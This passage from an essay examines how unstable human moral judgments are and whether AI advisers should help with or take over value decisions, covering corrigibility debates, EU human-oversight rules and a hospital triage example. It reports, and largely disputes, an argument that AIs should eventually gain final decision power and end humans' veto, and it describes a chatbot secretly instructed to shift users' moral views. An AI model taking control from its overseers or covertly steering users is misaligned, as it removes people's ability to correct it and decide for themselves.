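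Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019), in *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*, compare two readings of such experiments. On the first, the person who explains her answer is mistaken about what she chose. On the second, she is right about what she now thinks but hasn't noticed that it has changed. The second reading is worse for the safeguard because it means a slip of paper can change a moral view. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, provide some evidence for it. They altered the political answers of 140 people in a similar way. Participants corrected only half of the alterations, and their attitudes were still shifted when they rated the same issues again a week later.

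*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence from people's pupil responses and behaviour that they sometimes detect a switch covertly. Perhaps some of the people in the park sensed that something was wrong and went along with it to avoid awkwardness. But politeness doesn't easily explain why somebody's political views would change a week later.

These experiments make it harder to tell whether a decision is a person's own. A fluent explanation may look like the moral understanding that Alison Hills values, but it is weak evidence that the reasons came before the decision. The daughter could give her brother three good arguments for a position she had picked up five minutes earlier from a mistake on a form. A chatbot that keeps notes on its users could make such a mistake. If she told it in March that her father's wishes mattered more to her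 than his safety, and in June it opened with a summary that said the opposite, we shouldn't count on her to object.

### Philosophers and the order of the cases

Even professional philosophers, who examine moral judgements for a living, can be swayed by the order in which they read moral puzzles. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, showed pairs of familiar puzzles in different orders to philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. In one pair, based on the trolley problem, a bystander saves five people either by flipping a switch that sends the trolley down a side track, where it kills one person, or by pushing a heavy man in front of the trolley. When philosophers read about the push first, 73 per cent of them rated the two acts as morally equal, compared with 54 per cent when they read about the switch first. The other groups shifted by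 about as much.

The order of the cases also seemed to affect philosophers' principles. Of those who read about the switch first, 62 per cent endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which implies that the push is worse, compared with 46 per cent of those who read about the push first. They appeared to choose principles that fitted the verdicts they had just given.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, then looked for philosophers whose judgments did not depend on the order of the cases. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. This half spent about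 twice as long on the trolley cases as the others did, but the order influenced them just as much. It also had no less influence on philosophers who already knew the puzzles, claimed expertise in them or said they had held a stable opinion beforehand. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two trolley cases as equal when the switch case came first, and 56 per cent did when it came second. Only 99 of these specialists took part, so the true shift could be much smaller or larger than 30 points.

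The same people also answered versions of Tversky and Kahneman's disease puzzle. Among philosophers, 79 per cent chose the gamble when the options described how many people would die, and 32 per cent when they described how many would be saved. For the others, the figures were 83 and 43 per cent. So the wording determined the answer for nearly half of the philosophers, although 62 per cent of them said they were familiar with framing effects. One defence of this pattern is that readers take "200" to mean "at least 200". That is less plausible for philosophers, because many of them knew that the puzzle's numbers are meant to be exact.

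The later study did not reproduce the 2012 finding that the order of cases affects whether philosophers endorse the doctrine of double effect. In the later study, 59 per cent endorsed it when the switch case came first and 62 per cent when it came second, a difference well within chance. But the two studies used different sets of puzzles, and too few philosophers took the version closest to the original for a proper comparison. The evidence that order changes philosophers' verdicts on cases is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changes their principles.

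A later study, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021), found slightly more evidence for expertise. It tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople, with predictions fixed in advance. Framing influenced both groups overall, and its effect on the philosophers was somewhat smaller, but not to a statistically significant degree. The disease puzzle again produced the largest effect. In another scenario, a man can save five swimmers from a shark by diverting it towards a fisherman. Laypeople's answers depended on whether the question mentioned the five who would be saved or the one who would be killed, while the philosophers' answers did not detectably change. Horvath and Wiegmann regard this as a real advantage, though they accept that the result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of effects tested. They also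 found no sign of a bias that earlier researchers had reported in philosophers, so some of the biases reported in this literature are probably not real.

Some of the shifting is more defensible than it looks. On Schwitzgebel and Cushman's seven-point scale of moral badness, the push received an average rating of 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second. The switch received 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. People apparently have a fairly firm view of pushing a man to his death and a much less certain one of flipping the switch. Someone who has just condemned the push may notice that the switch also kills one person to save five, and judge it more harshly to be consistent. That is a kind of moral reasoning, but whether she reasons that way depends partly on which case she happened to read first.

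### The same question a week later

Opinions also change when the wording and order of the questions stay the same. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five, and asked them again six to eight days later. On average, 14 per cent of answers switched sides of the scale, ranging from 8 per cent for a dilemma about a transplant to 20 per cent for one about gas. More than half the participants switched sides on at least one dilemma.

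Few of these people seem to have changed their answers because they found better reasons, which would have been to their credit. When most of them came back for a third round, only 16 per cent said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and this group accounted for about a fifth of the reversals. Those who had changed sides once were also more likely to change again, which one would not expect if they had settled on a better answer. Some of the reversals may be due to carelessness, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge, and people who click through a survey for a dollar may take more care over a real decision.

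These rates are close to those at which AI models reversed their advice when Tennant and colleagues swapped the order of the reasons. The comparison is loose because the dilemmas and scales were different, and waiting a week differs from swapping two sentences. Still, it would be rash to assume that people are more consistent than the models.

A person who changes sides may still have weighed the reasons. The singing teacher might have found the cases for surgery and for waiting almost equal and chosen differently on Thursday than on Monday, and the decision would still have been hers. Consistency doesn't show that someone has weighed the reasons either, since a bigot may give the same answer every week for forty years without assessing anything. Instability is a warning sign, and it is most serious when no reason could explain the change, as when a person's answer changes because the same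 deaths are described differently.

On this evidence, most people's moral judgements are usually stable enough to be called their own. They are least stable on hard questions, which are also the ones people are most likely to take to an adviser. When a councillor's vote depends on the wording of an option, her values haven't decided the matter, but the AI's haven't necessarily decided it either. If a clerk chose the wording without thinking about it, nobody has answered the value question. But this weakness does make her easier to steer, so a failure of the third premise does more harm when the fourth is doubtful.

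### Questions that may be too hard

A person can hold a steady moral view and still be wrong. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Wei Dai argues that a good long-term future seems to require the right answers to many philosophical questions that humans find very hard. He lists five ways in which AI might still turn out well:

1. People solve the important problems in advance and program in the answers.
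2. They come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in.
3. AIs learn to philosophise from people, or use simulations of people.
4. Humanity stops technological progress before it settles space, and spends thousands or millions of years thinking.
5. AIs follow their users' wishes, and enough users care about philosophy for the answers to arrive eventually, with no disaster in the meantime.

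Dai thinks something is likely to go wrong on each of these routes, because people are fallible, companies compete and governments struggle to coordinate. The fifth route is the closest to the safeguard. If AI companies compete for customers, he expects them to give users what they ask for, so users would have to be cautious and care about getting philosophy right. An AI can't always make up for a user's weakness by asking what she wants, because she may not be competent to say. Dai and the AI researcher Rohin Shah disagree about how much consulting users would help.

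Bentham's Bulldog gives an example of a question on which a great deal could depend. Philosophers disagree about how to value a population. On the total view, its value is the sum of everyone's welfare. On a critical-level view, an extra life makes the world better only if the person's welfare is above some level c. If wᵢ is the welfare of person i, then

total view: V = Σ wᵢ

critical-level view: V = Σ (wᵢ − c)

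Suppose a government can settle an empty planet with either 10,000 people whose lives are barely worth living, at a welfare of 2 each, or 100 people at a welfare of 90. The total view favours the larger population, by 20,000 to 9,000. The critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount, c, from each person's welfare before adding. If c is 5, the smaller population scores 100 × (90 − 5) = 8,500 and the larger one 10,000 × (2 − 5) = −30,000, which is far worse than leaving the planet empty. So a government that picks the wrong theory may make things worse by settling the planet. Most voters have never considered the question, and specialists have not agreed on an answer.

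A commenter on Dai's post replied that people might never achieve the best possible future without solving such problems, but could still achieve a pretty good one, in which their descendants live happy lives. Dai accepted that there was a significant chance of this, but thought it unwise to rely on it. Another commenter drew an analogy with quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, which physicists made extraordinarily precise without clearing up its mathematical foundations. The analogy is encouraging but limited, because physicists could test their theory by experiment, and a civilisation that chooses the wrong value of c has no such test.

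The reply is persuasive for most decisions people face now. A council does not need a theory of population to decide whether to run night buses, and if it is wrong, it can cancel them. The reply is less persuasive for choices nobody can undo. A third commenter suggested postponing those, which would waste opportunities on an astronomical scale but also avoid mistakes on that scale.

Roman Leventov objected more bluntly to Bengio's original 2023 proposal, which he summarized as a plan for AI to do the science and humans to do the ethics. He pointed out that many humans, including scientists, have very bad ethics, and that an AI scientist would make them much more powerful but no wiser. He concluded that ethics should itself become a science, which people should then delegate to AI. People would only report what seems good or bad to them, and the AI would use those reports as evidence for its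 theories.

Leventov is right that a machine which only answers questions does nothing to improve the person who asks them. The landlord could get an excellent list of tenants from one without becoming any more ethical. But people can act unethically even if they can answer hard ethical questions. The landlord doesn't need help with population ethics, and he might already be able to explain why fraud is wrong. The cure is also doubtful, since it is far from clear that ethics can become a science, and an AI that is weak at philosophy would be a poor choice to run it.

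### Why two weak parties may not correct each other

People and AI advisers can't be counted on to catch each other's moral mistakes, because the ones an adviser misses often look right to everyone else too. Two proofreaders who each miss half of the misprints will catch them all between them only if they miss different halves.

Suppose a government puts 100 hard questions to a philosophically weak adviser, which gives 70 good answers, 25 bad but plausible ones and 5 absurd ones. Officials reject 80 per cent of the absurd answers. They can't tell the plausible bad answers from the good ones, so they reject only 10 per cent of each. These figures are invented, but the pattern resembles the finding by Landes and colleagues that only absurd reasons put people off.

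| The adviser's answers | Number | Rejected | Still standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 70 | 7 | 63 |
| Bad but plausible | 25 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| Absurd | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The officials accept 23.5 bad answers. They reject 6.5 bad answers and 7 good ones, so they have to answer those 13.5 questions themselves. If they get half of them right, they add 6.75 bad answers of their own, for a total of 30.25. The government would have done very slightly better to accept everything the adviser wrote, which would have left it with 30 bad answers.

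The check may still be worth having, because an official who is no good at philosophy can refuse to sign an order to stop treating everyone over eighty. Suppose each absurd answer would do ten times as much harm as any other bad one. Without the officials, the harm would be 25 + 5 × 10 = 75 units. With them, it would be 22.5 + 1 × 10 + 6.75 = 39.25 units, about half as much.

To catch more of the plausible mistakes, the officials would need some of the skill that the adviser lacks. If they could reject 60 per cent of the plausible bad answers, only 10 of those would get through. But an AI that learned about morality from human writing is likely to share many human blind spots. If most of those writers never considered the interests of some group, neither the AI nor the officials may notice that an answer leaves it out. The AI may also fail to correct the officials if it tends to agree with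 whatever they suggest.

None of this shows that the AI has taken over the decisions, because we can't tell from the number of mistakes whether the officials assessed the reasons themselves. They may have read the case for each of those 23.5 answers, thought about it and found it convincing. They would then be wrong in the way people are after reading a persuasive bad book, but the decisions would still rest on their own assessment of the reasons. If they had instead initialled all 100 answers without reading them, the AI would have settled every question, including the 70 it got right.

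### Whether to hand the decisions over

If people judge badly and may not improve in time, perhaps AIs should judge instead, as Bentham's Bulldog argued in his June 2026 essay for Forethought. He thinks AIs could become more virtuous than people, because developers can build them with moral aims, whereas evolution shaped people without any. He also expects them to become much more intelligent, and fast enough to handle crises that would be over before a cabinet could meet. He would first require strong evidence that the AIs are not hiding other motives and that their values are coherent but open to revision. The AIs should also prove themselves on smaller jobs, such as running a company, and for a period humans should make the most important decisions in consultation with them.

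He does not want that period to last for ever. He argues that giving humans a permanent veto would be like letting a complete amateur overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. Better advice would not be enough, because people often ignore moral conclusions they accept. For example, many people who decide that eating meat is wrong keep eating it.

The chess analogy depends on people knowing who the champion is, and anyone can look up Carlsen's results. To find out whether an AI is better than the best humans at philosophy, Bentham's Bulldog suggests benchmarks and a survey of professional philosophers. But professional philosophers' verdicts on the trolley problem depended on which version they read first. They may be better at recognising good philosophers than at judging trolley cases, but that possibility is a weak reason to give up control. The question of whether people could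 recognise philosophy beyond their own level also came up in Forethought's podcast with him. His main argument doesn't support handing decisions to an adviser that is bad at philosophy, although he expects that even an upgraded version of Claude would be an improvement on humans.

Another response is that the right to decide does not depend on deciding well. A patient may refuse an operation that her surgeon correctly believes she needs. His knowledge gives her a reason to listen, but it doesn't entitle him to operate. Many people think the same is true of a town or a country. Those who have to live under a decision have a claim to make it, and anyone who knows better has to persuade them.

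Bentham's Bulldog finds it plausible that democratic participation matters only for its results. He points out that societies already stop children from voting, and that nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments scientists develop. He also expects that conscious digital minds will one day vastly outnumber humans, and that keeping power in human hands would therefore disenfranchise far more beings than handing it to AIs would. As a compromise, he suggests that humans could keep the solar system while AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe.

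The cancer example works because the question is mostly technical. The public's claim to decide whether to spend the money on cancer or on dementia looks much stronger. Voters can also dismiss a representative who disappoints them. Bentham's Bulldog partly concedes this when he says that an early handoff should ideally be reversible, through some legal process for humans to take power back.

But the surgical patient makes the claim look stronger than it is, because she risks only her own life. The council also decides for children, visitors and people not yet born. The more a decision affects people who had no part in it, the more its quality matters, as in David Enoch's defence of moral deference. Even if the council should have taken better advice, that doesn't mean the adviser made the decision. If its members understood the night buses, thought about the deaths and voted for the crash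 barriers because they preferred an easier drive to work, the decision was still their own, even though it was a bad one.

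## Procedures meant to keep the decision with people

Governments, companies and hospitals can make rules about how people use AI advice, rather than relying only on an AI's weakness at philosophy to keep value questions in human hands. For example, they can require a person to approve every decision, or have the AI ask its user before it settles anything that depends on values. But an adviser that is bad at philosophy can undermine these rules too. Most of the evidence about the rules also comes from tasks that have a right answer.

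### Final human approval

The most familiar rule gives a person the final decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents that give people a role like this when governments use algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, as the European Union's data protection law does. Fourteen emphasise human discretion, for instance by reminding judges that they don't have to follow a computer's risk score. The other seven require "meaningful" human involvement, but none of them defines it.

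Human approval protects the second premise, because an official can reject the machine's answer. Green concludes, however, that people oversee machines poorly. They tend to defer to automated systems and check less for themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. Police in London believed that a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. Explanations sometimes increase people's trust in recommendations that are wrong. When people do overrule a machine, they often do it badly. American judges have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

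Green also mentions a success, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Most of his evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, and all of it is older than today's chatbots. A judge who detains a defendant the algorithm would have released may have misjudged the risk, or may care more about public safety than the algorithm's designers did. In the second case, the judge is making the kind of human value judgement the safeguard is supposed to preserve, even if it is harsh.

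Another of Green's findings is more troubling for value questions. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations. Nobody had advised them to care more about risk, and they didn't realise they were doing so. The algorithm might therefore change a judge's priorities even if she rejects its recommendation half the time.

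Courts have struggled to say how much influence is acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence under appeal partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it may never change a sentence, because it can only improve sentences by changing some of them. Similarly, a rule that a moral adviser must not affect anyone's values would forbid it from mentioning good reasons.

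Human approval can also shift blame onto the wrong people. After a false facial recognition match led to the arrest of an innocent Black man in Detroit, the companies behind the system and the city's police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green would rather have agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that people can oversee it effectively, and then submit the justification for public approval.

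The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on human oversight but shows some awareness of these problems. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, treat this clause as an attempt to remove a bias from human oversight by law.

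Making people aware of the risk is a weak remedy. Green cites evidence that automation bias survives training and explicit instructions to check the machine, and the Cornell researchers found that warnings did little to protect people from a slanted writing assistant. Article 14 goes further only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this rule for policing and border control.

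None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

Whoever approves a philosophically weak adviser's answers faces a further difficulty, because she normally sees only one of the answers it might have given. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that kept each moral conflict the same while varying how the story was told and how the model had to respond. Changing the response format, such as from choosing a label to giving free-form advice, reversed more verdicts than any other change. An office that designs a standard form for consulting an AI may therefore be determining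 some of the answers, and the person who approves them has no way to tell.

### Asking before value-laden steps

An AI could instead consult people whenever its work reaches a step that depends on values. This mainly protects the first premise, since the AI would no longer answer value questions on the way to a technical result. But it can only ask about steps it recognises as depending on values, which is a problem for an adviser that is weak at philosophy. In the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* in 2019, Rohin Shah and Wei Dai disagreed about a different problem, how being asked affects people. They were discussing a "corrigible" AI, one that accepts correction and tries to do what its overseers want.

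Shah thought this was the most promising route to a good future, though he was very unsure. Overseers who care about philosophy will worry that AI might change their values without anyone intending it. He argued that if they make this worry clear and are cautious enough, the AI will take care not to corrupt them.

Dai replied that people can want to be cautious without knowing how. In a fast-moving world the AI would be unsure about many things and would have to ask, and its questions might corrupt the person answering them. Suppose a health ministry's AI asks the minister whether it may count a death at eighty as a smaller loss than a death at thirty, then whether it may do the same for the death of someone with dementia, until she has answered forty such questions in a week. She might answer each one sensibly and still come to see trade-offs that used to disturb her as routine.

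Shah answered that a corrupting question would presumably also corrupt someone who thought of it herself, so the problem isn't specific to AI. The overseers and the AI could work out a theory of how values become corrupted, and the AI could hold back risky questions until the theory was ready. Dai doubted that the AI would be much help, because he thought it would need to distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones, which requires an understanding of philosophical reasoning that nobody has. Gaining that understanding is itself a philosophical problem, and technology would keep accelerating in the meantime. Any corruption that had already happened would probably not be reversed.

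They also disagreed about whose values the AI would consult. Dai expected companies to defer to their customers. Shah hoped most power would stay with the overseers and broader governance would stop users from seriously harming anyone else. Dai objected that this would give the overseers or their companies enormous power, which might corrupt them in a different way.

Much of the dispute is about whether AI will be worse at philosophy than at technology. Shah guessed that the gap might be no larger than in humans, and might even shrink, because humans are only just capable of philosophy and there is plenty of philosophical writing to learn from. Dai pointed out that scientists can check their ideas against experiments, and that the market pays more for technical ability. Shah admitted he had no good arguments for his optimism and cut it from the newsletter he was writing, but remained optimistic.

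If the adviser is philosophically weak, Dai has the stronger argument. Shah's point about questions that people think of themselves is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a minister on her own would not think of forty questions in a week, and she would phrase the ones she did think of in her own words. But Dai has not shown that asking is worse than not asking. An AI that never asks the minister about dementia will settle the matter without her. The sensible course is to ask less often and allow more time, which is easy when a ministry is planning next year's budget but very hard in an emergency.

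### Questions and reasons instead of verdicts

Some philosophers want the adviser to question its users and leave the conclusion to them. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, propose a system in which the user always has "the first and the final word". The user suggests a solution, the AI looks for weaknesses in it, and the user decides. The AI would check the user's facts, point out unclear concepts and faulty logic, and compare the user's view with the main ethical theories, common sense and the law. It could also warn users when they are too tired or hungry to think well, and advise them on how to carry out their decisions.

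This would protect the second and fourth premises, since the user has no verdict to copy and gets practice at moral reasoning. Lara and Deckers reject a rival design in which the user enters her values and the machine works out what they imply. She would only have to accept or reject the result. She wouldn't understand how it followed from her values, and she would have little reason to question them.

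Lara and Deckers also designed their assistant on the assumption that machines can't make moral judgements, because they think doing so requires emotional sensitivity. They imagine a man who collects unfamiliar animals that look like mussels. If the animals spoke to him as he put them into boiling water, he might be moved to change his mind, but a computer would go on treating them as mussels. A current chatbot would surely notice that the animals were talking. But if Lara and Deckers are right about less obvious cases, their proposal has the advantage of not relying on machines for moral judgements they can't make.

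Asking good questions also takes philosophical skill, because the assistant has to decide which of the user's concepts are unclear and which of her assumptions are worth challenging. *AI Moral Enhancement* notes that comparing the user's views with ethical theories and common opinion brings in substantive moral content, although Lara and Deckers present the comparison as neutral. In 1850, such an assistant might have warned an American abolitionist, but not a slaveholder, that her view departed from the law.

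Experiments provide some evidence that this kind of dialogue changes people's opinions. *Beyond argumentation* reports two experiments with 5,000 participants, in which an AI prompted some of them to set out the arguments for their position on a divisive American political issue. In the first, people with extreme views on gun restrictions related to mental health became more moderate after the dialogue than those who did reflective writing or had an AI correct their grammar. In the second, which covered abortion, handguns and voter identification, people with extreme views again became more moderate and also gave more money across party lines. The effects lasted a month in some cases but not others.

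Participants felt as much in control of their views as the comparison groups did, and the paper cites this as evidence that the dialogue preserved their autonomy. The evidence is weak, because people in other experiments felt that they had decided for themselves after an AI had influenced them. The transcripts, which are more informative, suggest that participants changed their views because they considered other perspectives, though their arguments did not improve. The effect was concentrated among people who had been unsure of their opinions and were easily swayed by political leaders. These people may also be the most likely to follow an AI's lead.

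It is also unclear whether moderation is an improvement. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* that someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale may have reconsidered, or may be tired or deferring to an authority. Their prototype, CONSIDER, argues against the user's view without trying to bring her to the middle. They follow John Stuart Mill, who thought an opposing view was worth hearing even if wrong, because people understand their own opinions better by defending them.

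A questioner can also push people without appearing to. Teng and colleagues secretly instructed a chatbot to shift participants' moral ratings, and it ended each reply with an open question. Participants found it no more convincing than a chatbot that asked about their pets, but their ratings still moved. An ordinary Socratic adviser would have no such instructions, but a weak one might accidentally ask hard questions about only one side.

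Developers, too, may not want an adviser that only asks questions. *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026) compares several possible characters for a model acting as a moral assistant. It finds the Socratic one strong overall but uneven, with a risk of seeming emotionally disconnected. It recommends a "Virtue Exemplar" as the default, with Socratic questioning only when a user explicitly asks to explore her values. Users who don't know that they face a value question would then rarely be asked anything that might reveal it.

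A less demanding alternative is for the adviser to list the evidence for and against each option without recommending one, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls Evaluative AI. Landes and colleagues provide some support for this approach, having found that a bare recommendation moved people about as much as one with good reasons. If people mostly defer to the recommendation, removing it should remove much of the deference, although the adviser still chooses the evidence.

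### Writing down a judgement first

An organisation can leave the AI's advice unchanged but make people commit to an answer before they see it. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. It protects the second premise by giving people their own view to compare with the adviser's. *AI Watchdog* (2026), summarising earlier studies, reports that cognitive forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make a single decision. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations helped only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem, which is seldom true of a moral question.

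The summary also includes an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, and they were least useful to people who don't much enjoy thinking hard. This failure should matter more to a hospital than the successes, because predicting violence is closer to the kind of decision a hospital has to make.

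Experiments on moral advice show that people can still change their minds after committing to an answer. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, the people who completely reversed a judgement had given their own answer before they watched a video of ChatGPT arguing against it from five perspectives. Participants in the study by Teng and colleagues and in the later experiments by Landes and colleagues also answered first. However, none of these studies had a comparison group that received the advice without answering first, so writing down a judgement may still have reduced the AI's influence.

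People can also take a disagreement as a sign that they are mistaken. In interviews by Venerina and colleagues, one person wondered whether they had misunderstood the questions. Another, who had heard the AI's reasons, agreed that it knew more about morality than they did.

The record is still useful afterwards, because a committee that has adopted an AI's view may otherwise sincerely believe it thought so all along. The members can use the record to see who changed sides and ask them why. They should probably keep it from the AI, though, since a sycophantic adviser that can read the record may simply agree with it.

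### Advisers with different values

People could also consult several advisers that start from different moral assumptions. If one counts lives and another counts years of life, their disagreement shows that the choice depends on values, even if neither says so. This helps with the third premise as well as the second, because each adviser may raise options and considerations that the others leave out.

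Lara and Deckers discuss an earlier proposal of this kind, in which Catholic experts might design one version of an adviser and other people could choose different versions. They worry that users would rarely switch, because people are often reluctant to change their values and may be even more reluctant if they think a reliable machine has advised them. The experiment in which most people preferred to continue with an AI that agreed with them supports this worry. Showing everyone all the advisers' answers would be safer than letting each person pick a favourite.

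The advisers also have to differ in more than vocabulary. If they are one model with three sets of instructions, they will probably share most of its blind spots, as cities that all consult the same AI would. A philosophically weak model may also represent moral views badly, for example by offering a utilitarian who has no qualms about harvesting organs and a defender of rights who never considers the consequences. The committee would then reject both views for the wrong reasons.

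Wolff gave people advice from an AI and a human at the same time, sometimes in agreement and sometimes in conflict, which is part of the design needed to test this procedure. A proper test would need advisers that are all AIs with different values, and a comparison group that consults only one.

### Ten courses of a drug

Suppose a hospital has twenty patients with a severe lung infection, ten younger and ten older, but only ten courses of the drug that treats it.

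| Patients | Chance of survival without the drug | Chance of survival with the drug | Years left if they survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 80% | 90% | 40 |
| Older | 30% | 60% | 10 |

If the younger patients get the drug, one more person survives on average (10 × 0.1), which adds 40 years of life. If the older patients get it, three more people survive on average (10 × 0.3), but that adds only 30 years. Treatment has to start by morning, and the medical director asks an AI which ten patients would benefit most.

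European law may require human oversight here, depending on the software used. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* lists emergency patient triage among the high-risk uses of AI, and the European Commission gives the example of a public authority's system that evaluates who is eligible for a health screening. Software that a public hospital bought to rank these patients would probably count as high-risk, but a general chatbot that the director asked for advice might not.

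A good adviser would ask the doctor whether by "benefit" she means saving more lives or more years of life. It could also report only the survival chances and leave the ranking to her. A weak one may assume that benefit means years and put the ten younger patients at the top. Even if it asks, its wording can influence her answer. A busy doctor may quickly say yes to "Shall I use life-years, as health economists usually do?" and no to "Shall I let three people die to save one?"

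Next, the director calls in a committee of five and has each member write down a view before hearing any recommendation. They need to see the table first, since they can't judge the case without the survival rates. Four want to save the most lives and one wants to draw lots. If the AI then recommends the younger patients and three members change sides, the committee will know and can discuss it. But their notes can't reveal the table's influence. Its last column lists the patients' remaining years, which may have made those years seem more important, much as a risk score makes judges think more about risk.

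The AI could question the members instead. It might ask someone who wants to save the most lives whether she would still choose the older patients if they had only one year left, and she may discover that years matter to her more than she had thought. It could just as fairly ask a colleague who prefers the younger patients what he would say to the families of the three who died. If the AI asks only the first question, it makes a one-sided case to the committee without recommending anything.

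Three advisers with different values would expose the assumption about years, because one would choose the older patients, another the younger ones, and another a lottery. The hospital should also ask each adviser several times. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), which tests 12 language models on moral decisions in healthcare, runs ten separate sessions for each condition and clears the conversation history between them. If an adviser's list changes from one session to the next, nobody should rely on it. But all three advisers might produce stable lists without mentioning that a hospital forty miles away has spare courses of the drug.

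Finally, the director signs. If she has followed the discussion and agrees with its reasons, the decision is hers as well as the committee's. If her deputy signs in her absence, he may see only ten names, each with a benefit score. He might catch a patient who is allergic to the drug, but he would not learn that the score already reflected a choice between counting lives and counting years of life.

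The hospital could avoid much of this by adapting Green's proposal for public approval in advance. Its board could publicly debate whether to save the most lives or the most years of life, months before the drug runs short and before anyone knows which patients will need it. The committee would then have a rule that people had time to argue about, and the AI would have one fewer value question to answer by accident. The committee would still have to consider exceptions, such as a nurse who caught the infection at work, and someone would still have to think of phoning the other hospital.
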